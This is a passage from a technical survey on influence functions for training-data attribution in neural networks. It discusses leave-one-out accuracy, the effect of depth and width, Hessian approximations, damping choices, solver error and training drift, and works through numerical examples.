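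*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) applied this theory to leave-one-out effects. Zhang and Zhang studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained only that layer's weights, and used squared loss with a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. They proved that kernel regression approximates the leave-one-out effects of a wide enough network to any desired accuracy. The theorem requires a width that grows at least as the eighth power of the number of training examples, far beyond any real network, but the approximation worked well at much smaller widths in their experiments. They trained classifiers on 5,000 images from two classes, either 7s and 9s from MNIST or cars and planes from CIFAR-10, and compared the kernel's predictions with retraining for the 40 most influential images.

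| Hidden units | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 20,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 80,000 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

These correlations are not for influence scores. The kernel method computes the result of leaving an example out exactly, with no Taylor approximation in the example's weight. The usual formula, with the inverse Hessian, can still fail in an infinitely wide network, and Zhang and Zhang show why. Let e_test be the trained network's error on the test example, eᵢ its error on training example i, and e₋ᵢ its error on that example when trained without it. In the limit of infinite width,

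influence score = a · e_test · eᵢ,

LOO effect = a · e_test · e₋ᵢ + ½ a² e₋ᵢ²,

where a measures how strongly the label of example i affects the test prediction. The last term is usually small. The main difference is that the influence score uses the network's error on an example it has trained on, where the LOO effect uses its error on an example it has never seen. A weakly regularised wide network fits its training labels almost perfectly, so eᵢ is close to zero and the score is too, even if leaving the example out would matter a great deal.

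As in linear regression, the ratio eᵢ/e₋ᵢ equals 1 − h, but h is now the example's leverage in the kernel regression. Because a very wide network has many more parameters than examples, only regularisation keeps h well below 1. Apart from the small last term, the relative error of the score is at least k/(k + μ), where μ is the strength of the regularisation penalty and k is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix for the training data. With k = 1, the error is at least 10% for μ = 9, 50% for μ = 1 and 91% for μ = 0.1. Zhang and Zhang varied the penalty over a 256-fold range on both datasets, and the average error followed this bound well.

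The bound concerns the size of the scores, but differences in leverage can also change their order. Zhang and Zhang found larger relative errors for training images in sparsely populated regions of the data, where few similar examples constrain the prediction. These unusual examples are often the ones users of influence scores most want to find.

For networks that stay close to their linear approximation throughout training, a different calculation can avoid much of this error. *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (Sun and Valaee, 2026) rewrites the influence function so that the amount of computation depends on the number of training examples and outputs, not the number of weights. When the formula uses the Hessian of the loss without the removed examples, as a Newton step does, it is exact for squared loss on a linearised network. It requires a matrix with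 one row and one column for each output on each training example. For ten classes and 50,000 images, that is 500,000 rows and 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries. Like the rest of the theory, the method does not cover networks that depart from their initial linear approximation as they learn.

### Sweeps with repeated retraining

Hong and colleagues varied depth and width with a much more thorough retraining benchmark. They used Digits, a dataset of 1,797 greyscale 8×8-pixel images of handwritten numerals, and trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,617 of them without weight decay. They then removed a random half of the training set, rather than a single image. For each of 100 such halves, they trained 50 networks from different random seeds and averaged their outputs, for a total of 5,000 retrainings per setting.

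They evaluated the estimates with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They predicted the effect of removing each group by adding up the influence scores of its members. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, over the 100 groups, between these predictions and the averaged results of retraining. An LDS of 1 means that the predictions rank the groups in the same order as retraining does.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell as the depth rose from one layer to four and then eight, with 16 units per layer and 100 epochs of training. It fell for all five curvature matrices tested, from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation that takes less computation. Because the score fell even with the exact Hessian, crude approximations can't be the whole reason that deep networks do worse. Increasing the width of a network with one hidden layer from 32 to 64 and then 128 units had a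 smaller effect.

Depth may not explain all of the decline. Every network in the depth sweep trained for 100 epochs, and the deeper ones may have been further from convergence. Hong and colleagues inverted each matrix without damping, instead discarding all eigenvalues smaller than 0.0001 in magnitude. They did not test other cut-offs, and this one may remove a different share of the directions at each depth. The confidence intervals were also fairly wide for the deep networks.

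### Which conclusions survive

The four sets of depth and width sweeps differ in almost every respect.

| | Basu and colleagues | Epifano and colleagues | Bae and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Iris | Iris | A tenth of MNIST | Digits |
| Examples removed | 1 | 1 | 1 | About 800 |
| Retraining | Warm start | Warm start, last layer only | Cold start, warm start and penalised variants | Cold start, 50 seeds |
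| Measure | Spearman | Spearman | Distance between outputs | LDS |
| Greater depth | Lower correlation | No significant effect | No strong relation | Lower LDS |
| Greater width | Lower correlation | No significant effect | Smaller linearisation error | Small effect |

The decline with depth is the better supported of the two findings. It appears both when single flowers are removed and retraining starts warm, and when half a dataset is removed and retraining starts cold. Both experiments used the exact Hessian. The two null results do not contradict it, because one concerns only the last layer and the other measures distances. But both declines come from small, fully connected networks, and their cause is uncertain. A linear approximation is likely to be less accurate for removing half the data than for removing one example. Deeper networks may also vary more from seed to seed, in which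 case scores from one network would predict the average of 50 others less well even if they described their own network accurately.

The evidence that width harms influence estimates is weak. It comes mainly from the Iris sweep, which stopped at 50 units, far too few for the theory of very wide networks to apply. Leverage may explain the drop there. If those networks had one hidden layer, as in the repeat, the 8-unit network had 67 parameters and the 50-unit network had 403, so parameters came to outnumber flowers partway through the sweep. In that case, the ratio of parameters to examples and the strength of the regularisation would matter more than width itself.

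A large number of parameters does not by itself make leave-one-out (LOO) effects unpredictable. The widest MNIST network that Zhang and Zhang retrained had about 63 million trainable weights, more than twice as many as a ResNet-50, and the kernel predicted its LOO effects almost perfectly. However, that network was shallow, regularised and close to linear in its weights, and a typical deep network may have none of these properties.

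## Curvature, damping and weight decay

Influence scores depend on the inverse of the Hessian, but in most deep networks the Hessian has no usable inverse because the loss is flat in some directions and often curves downwards in others. Practitioners therefore alter the matrix before they invert it, and this can change which training examples score highest.

### Flat and downward-curving directions

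A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and it is trained on one example with input 1 and target y. Its error is e = w₁w₂ − y. With squared loss, its Hessian has the rows (w₂², w₁w₂ + e) and (w₁w₂ + e, w₁²).

Suppose y = 1 and both weights equal 1, so the network fits the example perfectly. Both rows of the matrix are then (1, 1), and its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero arises because raising one weight and lowering the other can keep their product at 1, so the minima form a curve. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue is singular, meaning it has no inverse.

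Suppose instead that y = 0.9 and the weights are still 1. The error is 0.1, the rows become (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), and the eigenvalues are 2.1 and −0.1, so the loss curves downwards in one direction. This can't happen at a true minimum, but training often stops before reaching one.

Large networks have many more flat directions. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights and bias that feed a hidden unit and halving the weights that leave it does not change the network's output. Without weight decay, every hidden unit therefore adds a flat direction at a minimum of the loss.

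Splitting the influence score by eigenvector shows what inversion does in these directions. Let σₖ be the eigenvalues of H and vₖ the matching eigenvectors. Then

influence score = (1/N) Σₖ (vₖ · ∇L(z_test, θ̂)) (vₖ · ∇L(z, θ̂)) / σₖ.

Each term is the agreement between the test and training gradients along one direction, divided by the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is close to zero, even slight agreement produces a very large term. If the curvature is negative, the term has the wrong sign, because the formula moves the weights to the stationary point of the quadratic approximation, which is a maximum along that direction.

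### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The error e appears in only part of the small network's Hessian. The same split exists for any network. Let uᵢ be the network's outputs on training example i, Jᵢ the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and Bᵢ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Then H = G + R, where

G = (1/N) Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ Bᵢ Jᵢ,

R = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (∂L/∂uᵢⱼ) ∇²uᵢⱼ.

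G, the Gauss-Newton matrix, contains the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs and treats the outputs as linear in the weights. R contains the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights, with each output's curvature multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. In the two-weight network, G has the rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²), and R has zeros on the diagonal and e in both off-diagonal entries.

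When the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared loss and cross-entropy are, G has no negative eigenvalues, so replacing H with G removes the sign errors. The approximation error depends on the size of R, and Hong and colleagues describe two cases in which R is small. In the first, the network fits nearly every training example, so the derivatives ∂L/∂uᵢⱼ are close to zero. In the second, the network is very wide and stays almost linear in its weights, so ∇²uᵢⱼ is close to zero. In a ReLU network, R need not be small, but its entries for pairs of weights in the same layer are zero, as in the two-weight example.

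They also measured the size of R relative to H in their tanh networks. This ratio fell sharply during training and then levelled off. It rose steadily with depth and changed little with width. G is therefore a poorer approximation to H in deep or briefly trained networks.

G is still singular in most deep networks. Each training example adds at most one curved direction per output, so 50,000 images in ten classes give at most 500,000 curved directions. A ResNet-50 has more than 20 million weights, so at least 97% of the eigenvalues of G must be zero.

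### Damping

Damping adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix G, which raises every eigenvalue by λ. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that the damped matrix, G + λI, has only positive eigenvalues, so it always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped matrix to choose data for steering a model's internal activations.

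A very small λ makes the matrix invertible without making the scores stable. Take a model with two weights, a test gradient of (1, 0.1), and two training examples with gradients a = (1, 0) and b = (0.2, 0.1). Let the curvature be 1 in the first direction. Leaving out the factor 1/N, the scores are

a: 1/(1 + λ),

b: 0.2/(1 + λ) + 0.01/(σ + λ),

where σ is the curvature in the second direction. The table gives the scores for a nearly flat second direction and for one that curves slightly downwards. Example a has no gradient in that direction, so its score is the same in both cases.

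| Damping λ | a | b, if σ = 0.001 | b, if σ = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.20 | −0.91 |
| 0.009 | 0.99 | 1.20 | −9.80 |
| 0.011 | 0.99 | 1.03 | 10.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

With σ = 0.001, b scores five times as high as a when the damping λ is 0.001, but a scores three times as high as b when λ is 0.1. The order changes at about λ = 0.012. At low damping, almost all of b's score comes from the flat direction, where its gradient is only 0.1.

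When the eigenvalue σ is −0.01, light damping gives b a negative score, as if removing it would lower the test loss. Increasing the damping λ at first makes the error worse, because the score falls without limit as λ approaches 0.01, where the damped matrix becomes singular. Just above 0.01, the score is large and positive. Damping therefore corrects for a negative eigenvalue only if λ is well above that eigenvalue's magnitude, which is a reason to damp G instead of H.

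With very heavy damping, the scores become proportional to the dot products of the gradients, which are 1 for a and 0.21 for b. Increasing the damping therefore moves the estimate from the full influence formula towards a method that ignores curvature. K and Søgaard found that gradient dot products were far more stable between training runs than influence scores, so heavier damping would probably make influence scores more stable too, though not necessarily more accurate.

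Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) argue in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that gradients tend to be small where curvature is small, so every direction, however flat, contributes about equally to an undamped score. Damping multiplies each contribution by σ/(σ + λ), where σ is the curvature in that direction and λ is the damping term. A direction with curvature equal to λ keeps half its weight, and one with a hundredth of that curvature keeps about 1%. Hong and colleagues' cut-off is a more abrupt version of the same filter, since it discards small eigenvalues altogether.

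Damping removes contributions from the flat directions. This helps if they are mostly noise, because millions of small contributions can swamp the useful ones, but it also removes any real information those directions contain about which examples matter.

Methods that avoid the Hessian still require a choice of damping strength λ, or an equivalent. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance. It samples many sets of weights near the trained ones and measures how the loss on a training example varies together with the test quantity. A quadratic penalty on distance from the trained weights keeps the samples nearby. When the sampled distribution is approximately Gaussian, the result matches the damped influence function to leading order, with the strength of the penalty in place of λ.

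### Weight decay

Like damping, weight decay adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, because the second derivative of a squared penalty is constant. But weight decay is part of the training loss, so it changes the trained model and the result of retraining it, while damping changes only the influence estimate.

In the first worked example, with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 and no penalty, the gradient for the number 10 is −6 and the curvature is 1. Damping of 1 gives a predicted shift of −6/(4 × 2) = −0.75, but removing 10 actually shifts the mean by −2.

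If we instead add a weight decay penalty of ½θ² to each example's loss and use no damping, the fitted value is 2. The gradient for the number 10 is again −6 and the curvature is 2, so the predicted shift is again −0.75. The actual shift is now only −1, from 2 to 1. The estimate is the same as with damping, but it is much closer to the actual shift because the retrained model has the same penalty.

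Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five ReLU units on Iris. The Spearman correlation between influence scores and retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001. The predicted weight changes were then much further from those produced by retraining, and tanh networks showed the same pattern. Basu and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to error in the Taylor approximation.

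The comparison can't isolate the Taylor error, because only one of the two runs used damping. With a singular Hessian and λ = 0.001, the formula multiplies the gradient's component along every flat direction by 1,000. A different λ would have given different predicted changes for the same network, and possibly a different correlation.

Weight decay also mattered for the small CNN trained on a tenth of MNIST. Without it, the estimates were poor for every test image, both for the highest-scored training images and for those around the 30th percentile. But the correlations began to fall once the weight-decay factor exceeded 0.01.

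The results for larger networks are mixed. The table gives Pearson correlations for the highest-loss test image, with a weight-decay factor of 0.001 and with no weight decay.

| Network | MNIST, with | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.95 | 0.41 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
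| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Both VGG networks and ResNet-18 did better on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Their Spearman correlations rose as well, from 0.63 to 0.73, from 0.59 to 0.64 and from 0.42 to 0.69. With 40 points per correlation, however, neither these increases nor the falls for the deep networks on MNIST are clearly more than chance. Only the differences for the small CNN and LeNet, where weight decay helped greatly, are too large to be chance.

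Weight decay therefore made a clear difference in small networks, but its effect in deep networks was uncertain. One possible reason is that the penalty was too weak to make the deep networks' Hessians positive definite. In the form Basu and colleagues give, a factor of 0.001 adds only 0.002 to each eigenvalue, which would leave an eigenvalue of −0.01 negative.

### Solver error

Damping can also enter a calculation without anyone choosing it. LiSSA, the iterative solver introduced earlier, approximates the inverse by adding up a series, and users have to stop it after some number of steps J. Let α be the step size, which must be small enough for the series to converge. In a direction with curvature σ, the exact factor is 1/(σ + λ), and after J steps LiSSA has reached

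α Σⱼ (1 − α(σ + λ))ʲ = [1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ] / (σ + λ),

where j runs from 0 to J − 1. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues show that this is approximately 1/(σ + λ + 1/(αJ)). Stopping after J steps therefore has about the same effect as extra damping of 1/(αJ).

In the two-weight example with σ = 0.001, λ = 0.001 and α = 0.5, the correct score for b is 5.2. LiSSA gives 0.25 after 10 steps, 0.68 after 100 and 3.36 after 1,000, and gets close to 5.2 only after several thousand. Its score for a is correct to two decimal places after 10 steps. At 100 steps, LiSSA therefore ranks a above b, although b has the higher correct score at this damping.

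A negative eigenvalue has a more serious effect. If σ = −0.01, each term of the series is larger than the one before. The score for b is 0.83 after 100 steps and 98 after 1,000, and it keeps growing instead of converging to the formula's value of −0.91. Conjugate gradient also fails here, because the quadratic it tries to minimize has no minimum.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the flat directions, where LiSSA converges slowly, matter. They used damping of only 0.0001 to compute influence scores for networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). They then kept only the directions with curvature above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. Restricting the scores to high-curvature directions considerably lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The LDS also kept rising while LiSSA was still converging in the flat directions,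 long after it had converged in the steep ones.

In those networks, the flat directions contained useful information, and stopping the solver early lost some of it. Published results based on LiSSA may therefore understate how well a fully computed score could perform. LiSSA's step size is also hard to choose, because the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets and the LDS was very sensitive to it. The same researchers' solver, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up progress in flat directions and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

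On a quadratic loss, retraining for T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weights exactly as far as the undamped truncated series does with α = η and J = T. A short retraining run from a warm start therefore moves the weights much less in flat directions than full retraining would. Damping of about 1/(ηT) should match the short run better than an exact inverse does. In the example, this damping would give b a lower score than the undamped formula does, and the lower score would better predict what the experimenter measures.

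### Simpler matrices

Very large networks need a matrix that is easy to invert as well as free of negative eigenvalues. Three further approximations lead from G to K-FAC:

- The **block-diagonal** matrix keeps the entries of G that link weights within a layer and sets those between layers to zero, so that each layer's block can be inverted separately.
- **EK-FAC** assumes that the eigenvectors of each block have a simple structure, built from the eigenvectors of two small matrices. One describes the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. It then estimates the eigenvalue for each eigenvector from the data.
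- **K-FAC** uses the same eigenvectors but multiplies the eigenvalues of the two small matrices together, which is correct only if the inputs and the gradients are independent.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of G has 10¹² entries, whereas the two small matrices have about two million in total.

Hong and colleagues measured how much accuracy each step loses. They used the Digits networks described earlier, with eight layers of 16 units, and trained them for 10, 100 or 1,000 epochs. The table shows what percentage of the total fall in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC comes from each of the four steps.

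| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

After 10 epochs, dropping R caused most of the fall in score. After 1,000 epochs, it caused very little, as one would expect once the network fits its training data. Dropping the links between layers was then the largest single cause, at 47%. The five matrices also gave more similar scores by then, so the 47% is a share of a smaller total fall.

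They also measured the error in each approximate inverse by applying it to a training gradient, multiplying the result by the exact Hessian, and comparing the product with the original gradient. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with G accounted for only 3.5% of the total error but 72% of the fall in LDS. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 60% of the error and 18% of the fall. Evidently, a small error in the matrix can lower the LDS a lot if it lies in directions that affect the ranking.

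The result at 10 epochs complicates the case for using G instead of the exact Hessian. Hong and colleagues' cut-off removed only eigenvalues very close to zero, so the exact Hessian kept any larger negative ones, but it still gave better scores than G. In these small networks, keeping the information in R helped more than avoiding negative curvature.

These shares are imprecise. The intervals around the LDS were widest for deep networks and short training, the cases where R mattered most. The negative share for EK-FAC at 10 epochs, where a cruder matrix did slightly better, may be noise. Making the approximations in another order could also change the shares, since one error can offset another.

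The links between layers mattered more in deeper networks. In networks trained for 100 epochs, dropping them caused 9% of the fall in LDS with one layer, 25% with four and 26% with eight. The eigenvectors that K-FAC and EK-FAC share also matched the true ones less well in deeper networks. EK-FAC corrects only the eigenvalues, so it can't fix that mismatch.

Hong and colleagues avoided damping because it would have affected the five matrices differently and made the comparison unfair. Their results therefore don't show how the matrices compare with damping, as they are normally used. Damping makes every matrix more like a multiple of the identity, so heavy damping would probably narrow the gaps between them.

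### Choosing the damping

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied the settings of several attribution methods on MNIST, a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and a GPT-2 language model, and computed the LDS from 50 retrained models in each experiment. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradient, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models.

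Heavier damping helped in that test, although Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that flat directions contain useful information. The solver may explain the difference. Wang, Deng and colleagues ran conjugate gradient for only ten steps by default, and damping makes the equations easier to solve in that few steps. It also offsets any negative eigenvalues. Heavy damping can therefore be the best setting even though it discards useful information, if the solver could not have recovered that information anyway.

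TRAK, a related method, saves memory by randomly projecting gradients into fewer dimensions. Keeping more dimensions had sometimes lowered its LDS, even though it should preserve more information. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that this happened when the damping was too low. With more dimensions, the projected matrix is closer to singular and needs more damping. With suitable damping, the larger projections did better.

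Trying many values of λ and keeping the best is rarely practical, because each LDS needs dozens or thousands of retrained models. Anyone able to retrain that many models would have little need for influence scores. Researchers usually use a rule of thumb instead. For example, Choe and colleagues, following earlier work on large language models, set λ for each layer to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of that layer's curvature matrix.

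This rule has the advantage of scaling λ with the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both the eigenvalues and λ by ten, so the ranking stays the same. With a fixed λ such as 0.01, the ranking could change. The mean eigenvalue is also easy to compute, as the sum of the diagonal entries divided by the number of weights.

However, the mean depends on how many flat directions there are. In the two-weight example with curvatures 1 and 0.001, the mean is about 0.5 and the rule gives λ = 0.05, so a scores 0.95 and b scores 0.39. Adding 98 weights that have no effect on the loss lowers the mean to 0.01 and λ to 0.001. The ranking then reverses, with a scoring 1.0 and b scoring 5.2.

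Wang, Deng and colleagues propose a rule that depends on the test gradients as well as the eigenvalues. They replace the Hessian with the empirical Fisher matrix F, the average over the training set of each gradient times its own transpose. For a test gradient g, they compute

tₘ = gᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵐ F g for m = 1, 2 and 3,

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when λ is so large that the formula divides every direction by nearly the same number, and close to 0 when the formula scales up a few flat directions far more than the rest. The rule is to choose the λ for which the average ξ over a set of test examples is closest to 0.5, which requires no retraining.

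If the curvatures in the two-weight example are the eigenvalues of F, ξ reaches 0.5 at about λ = 0.0135. At that λ, a scores 0.99 and b scores 0.89. The 98 idle weights would not change the result, because directions with zero curvature add nothing to t₁, t₂ or t₃.

Theory only partly supports the rule. Wang, Deng and colleagues prove, under assumptions that they admit do not always hold, that adding a little damping improves a version of the LDS based on Pearson correlation. They also prove that more damping keeps helping as long as a second quantity exceeds ξ. Computing that quantity would require retraining, so they replace it with the constant 0.5, which they chose because it worked well, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

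They tested the rule in six settings, from logistic regression on MNIST to a transformer that generates piano music. The chosen λ generally did much better than no damping and in many cases was close to the best value. They also tried setting λ to the eigenvalue at a fixed percentile, from the 10th to the 90th, but no single percentile worked well in every setting. They did not compare the rule with setting λ to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue.

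The rule is designed to give a high LDS, which is measured by removing large random groups of examples. The damping that suits this task may not be the best for estimating the effect of removing one example. A correlation measured at a single damping value λ can't show whether influence functions failed or λ was poorly chosen, so reporting results for several values is a simple safeguard. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports results for five values between 0.005 and 0.1.

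## Unconverged models and the choice of checkpoint

The derivation of the influence score assumes that the gradient of the training loss is zero at the trained weights. Developers usually stop training before that point, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. More training then moves the weights even if nobody removes an example. This drift distorts both the retraining benchmark and the influence score.

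### Drift in a small example

The earlier model predicts a single number θ for the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. Full training would bring θ to 4, but in this example training stops at θ = 1. An experimenter then removes one number from the data and continues training until the model converges. The test example has the value 5, so its loss starts at 8.

| Removed | Change in θ | Change in test loss | Change in θ, minus drift | Change in test loss, minus drift |
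|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +3.00 | −7.50 | – | – |
| 10 | +1.00 | −3.50 | −2.00 | +4.00 |
| 3 | +3.33 | −7.78 | +0.33 | −0.28 |
| 2 | +3.67 | −7.94 | +0.67 | −0.44 |
| 1 | +4.00 | −8.00 | +1.00 | −0.50 |

The test loss falls by 7.5 even when no number is removed. Subtracting this drift from the raw changes gives the true leave-one-out (LOO) effects, which show that the number 10 was helping. Without the subtraction, all four numbers seem harmful, because the test loss falls whichever one is removed.

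The raw changes still rank the four numbers correctly, because the drift adds the same amount to each. Adding a constant changes neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation for a given test example. Drift lowers these correlations only if it varies between retraining runs, as it can when each run uses a different batch order.

Stopping early also affects the estimate. At θ = 1 the gradients for 10, 3, 2 and 1 are −9, −2, −1 and 0, so the influence formula predicts shifts of −2.25, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. The true effects of removing 3, 2 and 1 are all positive. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive a formula that allows for the drift. Let d = −H⁻¹∇J(θ̂) be the approximate shift from further training on all the data. The predicted effect of removing z is then

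(1/N) H⁻¹ [∇L(z, θ̂) + ∇²L(z, θ̂) d].

The bracket is approximately the gradient that z would have after the further training. In the example, d = 3 and the predictions become −1.5, +0.25, +0.5 and +0.75, exactly the same as for the converged model. Koh and Liang dropped the extra term on the grounds that d is small near a minimum. Wei and colleagues also leave it out of their main experiments, to match existing methods, so those results don't show how much it would help in a real network.

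### The ImageNet run

Drift can be large in a real network. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet until the correct label was among its top five predictions for 92.302% of test images. They picked two test photographs at random: a kit fox (loss 2.634) and a gila monster (loss 0.081). For each photograph, they took the 50 training images with the highest influence scores and removed them one at a time, retraining after each removal from a warm start for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training. The correlations between scores and measured effects were all below 0.15.

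They then trained the original network for two more epochs on all the images. Its top-five accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, but the loss on one of the two photographs fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The photograph whose loss fell must have been the kit fox, since the gila monster's loss was too small to drop that far. Each image has less than a millionth of the weight in the training loss, so changes this large from extra training could easily exceed the effect of removing one image.

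Whether drift explains the low correlations is less certain. Drift could have lowered them only if its amount varied between retraining runs. Basu and colleagues found that the measured effects were highly variable and conjecture that incomplete convergence was partly responsible, but one continued run can't show how much the drift varied.

They also compared the gradient norm with that of a standard pretrained ResNet-50, and found values of 20.18 and 15.89. The comparison is weak evidence about convergence, because they averaged the norms over batches of 128 images. Batch gradients cancel one another at a minimum of the loss, but each one still has a norm well above zero.

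### Continued training as a control

The control for drift is to continue training on the full dataset and subtract the result from that of each run with an example removed. Both runs should use the same learning rate, length and batch order. Wei and colleagues also average the difference over many batch orders.

They applied this control to small networks on four tabular datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they removed 50 or 100 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time, and repeated each removal with 100 batch orders. To remove an example, they subtracted 1/N of its loss from the loss on every batch, so that the effect did not depend on which batch contained it. The BERT experiments took 5,000 runs and about 1,000 hours of GPU time.

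On SST-2 and one tabular dataset, subtracting the run with nothing removed still left an offset that was common to all the examples and changed from epoch to epoch. The main results are therefore measured relative to the average change over all the runs with an example removed. This forces the measured effects to average zero, so they can't show whether the chosen examples helped or hurt overall.

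Wei and colleagues compared estimates with measured effects by cosine similarity, which is sensitive to a constant offset, unlike a correlation. Averaging over more batch orders always improved the match, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. Gradient dot products matched the measured effects well at first, but less well as the further training went on. Influence scores from conjugate gradient or LiSSA never matched as well as the dot products did at their best, but their match generally held steady or improved with more training. All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data.

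Removing drift does not make training from a warm start equivalent to retraining from scratch. Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch on the two regression datasets, and both kinds of score were nearly uncorrelated with the results.

Bae and colleagues deal with drift differently, by replacing the training loss with an objective that the current weights already minimise. Incomplete convergence caused less disagreement as they trained an MNIST network for more epochs. It was the largest source of disagreement in a small transformer language model, which they trained for only ten epochs because it soon began to overfit.

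### Five assumptions about training

Even without drift, an influence score may fail to predict the effect of removing a training example. Schioppa and colleagues examine five assumptions behind influence methods and offer remedies for all but the last.

1. **Convexity.** The usual derivation requires a unique minimum. They prove that an invertible Hessian is enough. If an example's weight changes slightly, there is exactly one nearby point where the reweighted loss has the same gradient as the original loss had at the trained weights. If those weights were a local minimum, so is the nearby point. If the model had not converged, the gradient there is not zero, and training would not stop there.
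2. **An invertible Hessian.** In their ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularisation was only about 0.0001. Their remedy is to hold the weights fixed in the flat directions and use only the eigenvalues of largest magnitude.
3. **An irrelevant training path.** A suitable minimum may exist nearby without retraining ever reaching it. TracIn takes some account of the path because it uses several checkpoints.
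4. **Independent training steps.** TracIn's sum ignores the fact that removing an example at one step changes the weights, and therefore the gradients, at every later step. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term.
5. **Small divergence.** A linear extrapolation requires the run with the changed loss to stay close to the original run.

The missing term appears when one differentiates through the training steps themselves, a calculation known as unrolled differentiation. Let sₜ be the rate at which the weights after t steps change as example z loses weight. For gradient descent with learning rate η,

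sₜ₊₁ = sₜ − ηHₜsₜ + η∇L(z, θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and s₀ = 0. TracIn leaves out the middle term, which determines whether the two runs stay together. Suppose the curvature in some direction has a constant value σ, the example's gradient in that direction is always 1, and η = 0.1. The table shows the value of s in that direction.

| Curvature σ | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | Influence formula |
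|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | undefined |
| −0.01 | 10.5 | 172 | 2.2 million | −100 |

Where the curvature is positive, s settles at the value given by the influence formula, although this takes thousands of steps if the curvature is slight. Where the curvature is zero, s grows at a constant rate, and where it is negative, s grows exponentially and the formula gives the wrong sign. Without the middle term, s would be 10 after 100 steps at every curvature, which is accurate in the nearly flat directions but ten times too large in the steep one.

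Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between a run with the original loss and one in which an example's weight has changed by ε. It is

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS)),

where S is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps so far, C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change. Real runs might diverge much more slowly than this, so they trained BERT and a ResNet with extra weight on 16 training examples. The distance from the original run did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then at a slower rate.

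They infer that the linear extrapolation must fail as training continues. Exponential growth alone doesn't imply this, since for small enough ε the difference between the runs at any given step is still approximately proportional to ε. The extrapolation fails when the runs are so far apart that the loss curvature differs between them, and exponential growth makes this happen sooner.

### How long a score remains predictive

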